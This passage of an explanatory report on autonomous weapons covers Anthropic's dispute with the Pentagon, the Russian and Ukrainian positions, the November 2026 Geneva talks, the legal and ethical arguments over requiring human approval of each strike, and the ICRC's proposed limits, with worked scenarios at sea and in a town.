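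Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that models like Claude were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that a California court found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but that the appeals ruling still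 stood in mid-November.

### Russian and Ukrainian positions

Russia's government officially considers the loss of meaningful human control unacceptable, but doubts that anyone can define "meaningful" without politicising the question (Zysk, 2023). In Geneva in November 2026, Russia opposed legally binding rules on human control, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. These positions are compatible if each state decides for itself what meaningful control requires.

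Russia's conduct makes it doubtful that its stated position requires human approval of each target. If Bondar is right that Russia has used the V2U with full autonomy, nobody could have approved the individual targets in those attacks. The government would then have to argue that a crew exercises meaningful control by choosing the drone's area or mission before launch, or accept that its forces have departed from its stated position. It is unclear whether Russian commanders have received a written order on the matter. The 2021 account of a Su-57 pilot having the final say over the Okhotnik described one planned aircraft and would not apply to a cheap catapult-launched drone.

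Ukraine's official position, as its defence ministry wrote in August 2026, is that a human operator makes the final decision on both selecting and engaging targets. Taken literally, this is stronger than anything in American policy, because it covers the choice of target as well as the decision to use the weapon. Azov's unit policy on the Hornet is similar.

A dev.ua report suggests a narrower rule, under which the government bars AI from the final stage of attacks on people. Such a rule would leave open whether software may attack an unoccupied launcher or a fuel tank without approval. The Crimean test that Fedorov, the former defence minister, described would break the ministry's rule as written, but might not break a rule about attacks on people if the drone searched only for equipment. The distinction between people and equipment is hard to apply in practice because a launcher usually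 has a crew.

A published order could clarify the rule by stating which weapons and targets it covers, whether it applies to experiments, who may grant exceptions and what a drone must do after losing its link. Without such an order, a Ukrainian commander and a foreign observer could disagree about whether a particular attack complied with the rule.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2017 they moved from informal meetings to a formal group of government experts. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision that most others want.

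On 21 November 2026 a conference of the convention's members in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The conference left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

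Most of the states that took a side wanted a binding agreement. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Fewer countries support a complete ban, about 30 according to the Congressional Research Service in March 2026. A binding agreement could allow some autonomous weapons while limiting their use.

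The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Reuters reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a slower, five-year path to a non-binding agreement. It had already shown a preference for voluntary commitments in November 2023, when the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A year later, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. A government that breaks such a declaration may face criticism, but it has not violated a treaty.

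The two-year timetable is shorter than the one the United States proposed, but it only sets a deadline for the experts' work, and governments may still reject the result. They could spend much of that time arguing over how to describe human control. "Appropriate judgment" would allow the attack in the forest example, but a requirement that a person approve each target would not. Whether "meaningful control" would allow it depends on how the experts define "meaningful".

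Even a binding text might not require final human approval. The draft that Human Rights Watch described earlier in 2026 includes limits on target types, area and duration, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. A drone could meet all of these conditions and still choose its own targets. Deactivation would be the hardest condition for a V2U without a modem to meet, unless the experts accepted a shutdown timer as enough.

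If consensus fails, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. They could then adopt stricter rules without American or Russian consent. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the mine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty.

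## Arguments for and against a person approving every strike

The experts drafting rules in Geneva could require a person to approve each target or set a looser requirement. Both sides of the debate generally accept that people should decide to launch a weapon, but they disagree about whether someone must also look at the particular target before the drone attacks it.

### Judgements the law expects from people

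Supporters of compulsory approval often start with the laws of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that the rules on attacks assume a person is judging the situation. Under these rules, attackers must assess whether a target is lawful and whether civilian harm would be excessive, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

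These judgements can depend on things a camera does not record. In one of the paper's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected from attack if acting for personal gain, but not if helping the enemy. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look the same in sensor data as one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

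People who activate an autonomous weapon don't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore says they must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

Opponents of requiring approval for every strike can answer that the ICRC's legal argument allows people to judge in advance, provided they do it properly. The ICRC itself accepts some autonomous weapons on those terms. Its argument supports requiring final approval only where nobody could reasonably foresee all the possible strikes, not for every strike.

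The ICRC does not accept a drone's lack of a radio as an excuse for failing to call off an attack. If an army could feasibly have used a weapon that let someone intervene, and doing so would have reduced civilian harm, the law may have required it to do so.

### Responsibility for a wrong strike

If software picks the wrong target, responsibility could lie with the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander who deployed the weapon or the state that authorised it, according to Small Wars Journal. Requiring human approval would at least give investigators a named person who made a decision at a known time.

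Defenders of autonomy reply that the commander is responsible in any case. The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of the First Additional Protocol as a basis for command responsibility. But those articles concern commanders who fail to prevent or punish breaches by their subordinates, and a detector is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the decision to launch was itself unlawful. They might be able to if the commander sent the drone to search a crowded market, but not if the drone had passed its tests and then mistook a bus for a troop carrier in unusual light.

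Approval can also put the blame on someone with little influence over the mistake. The commander in The Cove's scenario must answer for recommendations from a system they "neither built nor reviewed". If the confidence threshold was too low, the people who set it share the responsibility. A record of who chose the threshold, target types and area would help investigators whether or not anyone approved the final strike.

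### The same mistake in many drones

Drones with the same software can repeat an error on a scale that individual pilots rarely match. Suppose an update makes a detector mistake one model of bus for a troop carrier, and 100 drones each encounter such a bus. If no person had to approve strikes, all 100 would attack, whereas operators who caught nine mistakes in ten would reduce that to 10. The first few refusals would also alert the army to the fault, so it could ground the remaining drones.

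Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every drone, while retraining hundreds of pilots takes much longer. People can also repeat each other's mistakes if they all rely on the same outdated target list. But an army can't correct a fault it doesn't know about, and it won't learn of one from a drone that sends nothing back. This argument therefore supports keeping a link to the drone more than it supports requiring approval for each strike. A supervisor who didn't approve each strike could also notice the first wrong attack, but only after the software had begun it.

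Small Wars Journal warns that if both armies use weapons that react without people, the fighting could escalate before anyone has time to calm it, much like a stock-market "flash crash". Requiring a person to approve each strike would slow the escalation, but an army that expects its opponent to strike without approval has a reason to do the same.

### Whether a machine should decide that a person dies

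Some people would object even to a drone that never made a mistake. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and quotes a Red Cross expert's complaint that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting, objects that such weapons effectively replace human decisions about life and death with software.

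One argument for human approval is that someone should at least have considered the person the weapon is about to kill. Critics can answer that war has never met that standard. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Defenders can reply that the gunners choose where the shell goes and that most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, so it sees the ban as a precedent.

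If autonomous drones killed fewer civilians than crews who approved each strike, people who think machines must never make this decision would have to accept the additional deaths. People who care only about the number of deaths would have to support letting drones strike without human approval. No published comparison shows that autonomous drones would kill fewer civilians, so the choice is hypothetical for now.

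To answer the moral objection, the person approving a strike must also think about the decision, and a fraction of a second is too short for that.

### Jamming and the cost of waiting

One military argument against compulsory approval is that the operator may lose the radio link before the drone strikes. Military expert Roman Svitan told Komersant Ukrainian that at long range an operator often can't see the target because of jamming or the *radio horizon*, the distance beyond which the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. Over flat ground, an antenna 10 metres high can reach a drone flying at 100 metres up to about 54 kilometres away, but a drone close to the ground only up to about 13 kilometres away. With the same antenna, a drone diving on a lorry 40 kilometres away would lose contact about 43 metres above the ground, even without jamming.

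Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN add that armies without a satellite network or a chain of relay stations can strike far behind the front only at places whose coordinates they already know. Drones that find their own targets could also attack moving vehicles there.

These are good reasons to put software on board, but they don't always make human approval impossible. If the link drops only during the final dive, terminal lock-on can keep the drone on a target that a person has already approved, and relays and satellite terminals can extend the link's range. Requiring approval becomes a problem when the link fails before anyone has found a target, because the drone then can't strike and the enemy's launcher survives.

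A country fighting for survival may decide that requiring a person to approve every strike puts it at too great a disadvantage. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". Yevgeny Ievlev, a Ukrainian serviceman, told Komersant Ukrainian that drones had significantly reduced the effect of Russia's advantage in troop numbers. An army with fewer people has more to gain from a weapon that doesn't take up an operator's time.

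Hoskins plausibly predicts what states will do, but that does not show they are permitted to do it. The laws of war bind both sides, whoever started the fighting, because otherwise each could declare its own survival at stake and ignore them. The advantage may also be short-lived if the enemy copies the weapon. Ukraine would also put its own citizens at risk, since they are many of the civilians near its targets in occupied territory.

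### Large numbers and a 25 per cent error rate

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that a 25 per cent error rate is unimportant when drones are cheap and plentiful. They say this to explain why Russia might drop human control, not to recommend it. The argument is often right about wasted drones. If each drone has an independent 25 per cent chance of failing, three drones sent after one launcher all fail only 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent, of the time. An army that sends three drones after each of 100 launchers should therefore destroy about 98 of them.

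But 75 of the 300 drones should also fail, and what they hit depends on how they fail:

| What the failed drones do | Wrong objects hit by 300 drones |
|---|---|
| All crash harmlessly | 0 |
| One in five hits a wrong object | 15 |
| All hit wrong objects | 75 |

The error rate matters because errors can mean hitting the wrong target. Under the laws of war, the attacker has to weigh the expected civilian harm, and the drone's low price does not reduce that harm.

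Sending more drones may not help the attacker. If the first drone's detector misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, the second and third drones will probably miss them too. If all failures were shared like this, three drones per target would miss the same 25 launchers in every 100 as one drone would.

### Human error under stress

Hoskins calls human-in-the-loop approval "a nonsensical argument" because the speed and authority of AI put operators under pressure to defer to it. He also says that an operator who disagrees with the AI and is later proved right has changed nothing. That would be true if the attack went ahead anyway. But if a strike cannot proceed without the operator's approval, a refusal stops it and can spare the people at the target.

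Automation bias weakens human approval as a safeguard, but even having an operator who approves every proposed strike does no more harm than having none. The drawbacks of requiring approval are delay and any real targets the operator wrongly rejects.

Approval can still do harm if it makes the army less careful with the software. In the earlier detector example, the looser threshold produced about ten false alarms in a search and the stricter one about one. An army that trusts its operators may choose the looser threshold to find more targets. The operators would then have to reject nine in ten false alarms to keep wrong attacks as low as the stricter threshold would without human approval. If they reject only half, there will be about five wrong attacks per search instead of one.

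*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of exercises from the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. A fair test would compare the two in the same conditions and include both the strict threshold and the tired operator.

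Software can also guard against human mistakes without choosing targets. The Cove describes an Australian proposal called "minimally-just autonomy", in which weapons are trained to recognise surrender signals and protected objects and to avoid attacking when they detect either. A drone built this way could abort a strike that a hurried operator had approved, but it would still need the operator's approval for any strike it carried out.

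### Approving an area and a target type

Many defenders of autonomous weapons say that a commander who chooses the area, time and target type has already made the human decision. Persi Paoli and colleagues, like the US government, treat "judgement" as broader than direct control of a weapon, and they include decisions about the weapon's design. The commander may also be better placed to judge than the operator, with hours to prepare, a legal adviser and intelligence from several sources, while the operator may have only a few seconds of blurred video.

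Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute for this control in use". The commander decides based on a forecast, which may be wrong by the time the drone finds a possible target.

How quickly it goes wrong depends on the place. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour, and the drone searches for *t* hours. Then

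chance that at least one vehicle enters = 1 − e^(−*rt*).

In a remote forest where a civilian vehicle arrives once every ten hours on average, the chance that one will arrive during a half-hour search is about 5 per cent. On a road where one arrives every ten minutes, the chance is about 95 per cent. A commander who orders a drone to attack any launcher it finds in the next half hour is making a fairly well-informed decision in the forest, but on the road can be almost certain that civilians will appear and has to rely on the software not to attack them.

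### The Red Cross's middle position

The Red Cross does not demand a person's approval for every strike. An advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026) says that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Instead, the organisation wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds: weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people. For the rest, its position paper proposes these limits:

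- **Targets.** The weapon may attack only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A hotel where soldiers are staying is a military objective only because of its present use, so it would not qualify.
- **Time and area.** Users restrict how long the weapon operates and where.
- **Scale.** They also restrict the number of strikes it can make.
- **Civilians.** They use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
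- **Supervision.** A person can watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off as far as this is feasible. If it is not, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The limits on time and area make it easier to judge the possible strikes in advance, as the forest and road examples show. The self-destruct requirement has a precedent from 1907, when states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them.

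The limits would not fully satisfy either side. People who think a machine should never decide to kill a person would object that tanks and warships have crews. Commanders would find the rule on civilians strict because it would exclude most towns and many roads near the front.

The prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects is also unclear. The ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning as likely examples, but much of its concern is about software that continues to change after launch. A typical detector on a drone is trained before the mission and does not change in flight. Depending on how broadly the prohibition is read, it could cover almost every drone that uses a trained detector to choose its own targets, or very few.

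The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that bans work best before armies field a weapon, as with blinding lasers. That opportunity may be closing, given the reported drone attack on soldiers near Chasiv Yar. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the UN experts to add two rules that were missing from the draft before them in the summer of 2026. One would restrict targets to military objectives by nature. The other would ban targeting people, and would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

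ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Her statement is consistent with the proposed limits, because the ICRC treats restrictions set before launch as part of that control.

### An aircraft sent against a radar at sea

Suppose staff have located an enemy warship by its air-defence radar and send an aircraft of the Okhotnik's type to attack it with a missile. No public evidence shows that the Okhotnik could do this without a person's help, but this is a favourable case for autonomy. The ship is a military objective by nature, it is the only target, and the open sea may be free of civilian vessels.

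If the flight takes half an hour and the target warship sails at 56 kilometres an hour, the ship could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of its last known position, an area of nearly 2,500 square kilometres. The aircraft can search for the ship's air-defence radar signal while the radar is transmitting, much as the Harpy does, but its software must distinguish that signal from the navigation radars on merchant ships. If the warship's crew switch their radar off, the aircraft has to search by shape or heat and could mistake a ferry or tanker for the warship.

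Final human approval would have few drawbacks here as long as the link works. If the target ship is 40 kilometres away, the aircraft's crew might have a couple of minutes to check that it has not surrendered and that no rescue vessel is alongside. If they are unsure, the aircraft can return with its missile.

If jamming cuts the link, letting the attack continue is defensible provided the aircraft still detects the right signal, stays inside its assigned area and can fire only at that ship, and recent reconnaissance shows no civilian vessels in the area. If the signal disappears too, the aircraft should turn back. A rule requiring final approval in every case would forbid the attack as soon as the link failed, whereas the Red Cross's limits might permit it.

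### A small munition searching a town

Sending a loitering munition to search a town for enemy vehicles would fail the ICRC's test because civilians are almost certainly present. Many of the possible targets would fail it too. The ICRC notes that a utility truck used by soldiers may look like one in which civilians are fleeing. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian service by the afternoon.

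Restricting the munition to tanks would make recognition easier, but the detector's score would still not account for people nearby. The commander can't properly weigh the harm to them before launch without knowing which street the munition will strike.

The military advantage is also uncertain. According to the ICRC, a commander who attacks several radars may consider what each strike contributes to destroying the whole air-defence system. If the munition comes across an unrelated lorry, the commander has to justify that strike separately.

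With a working link, an operator can look along the street while the munition circles and can refuse the attack, so the case for compulsory approval is much stronger in a built-up area than at sea. If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, the munition should abandon the attack, even though a real launcher hidden among the houses may survive and fire again. The army can avoid some of these losses by having a reconnaissance drone watch the launcher and guiding the munition to it.

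A fixed destination would not be enough by itself, as the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia show. Some residents usually stay behind when a town is evacuated, so a commander who argued that it was empty would probably be wrong.
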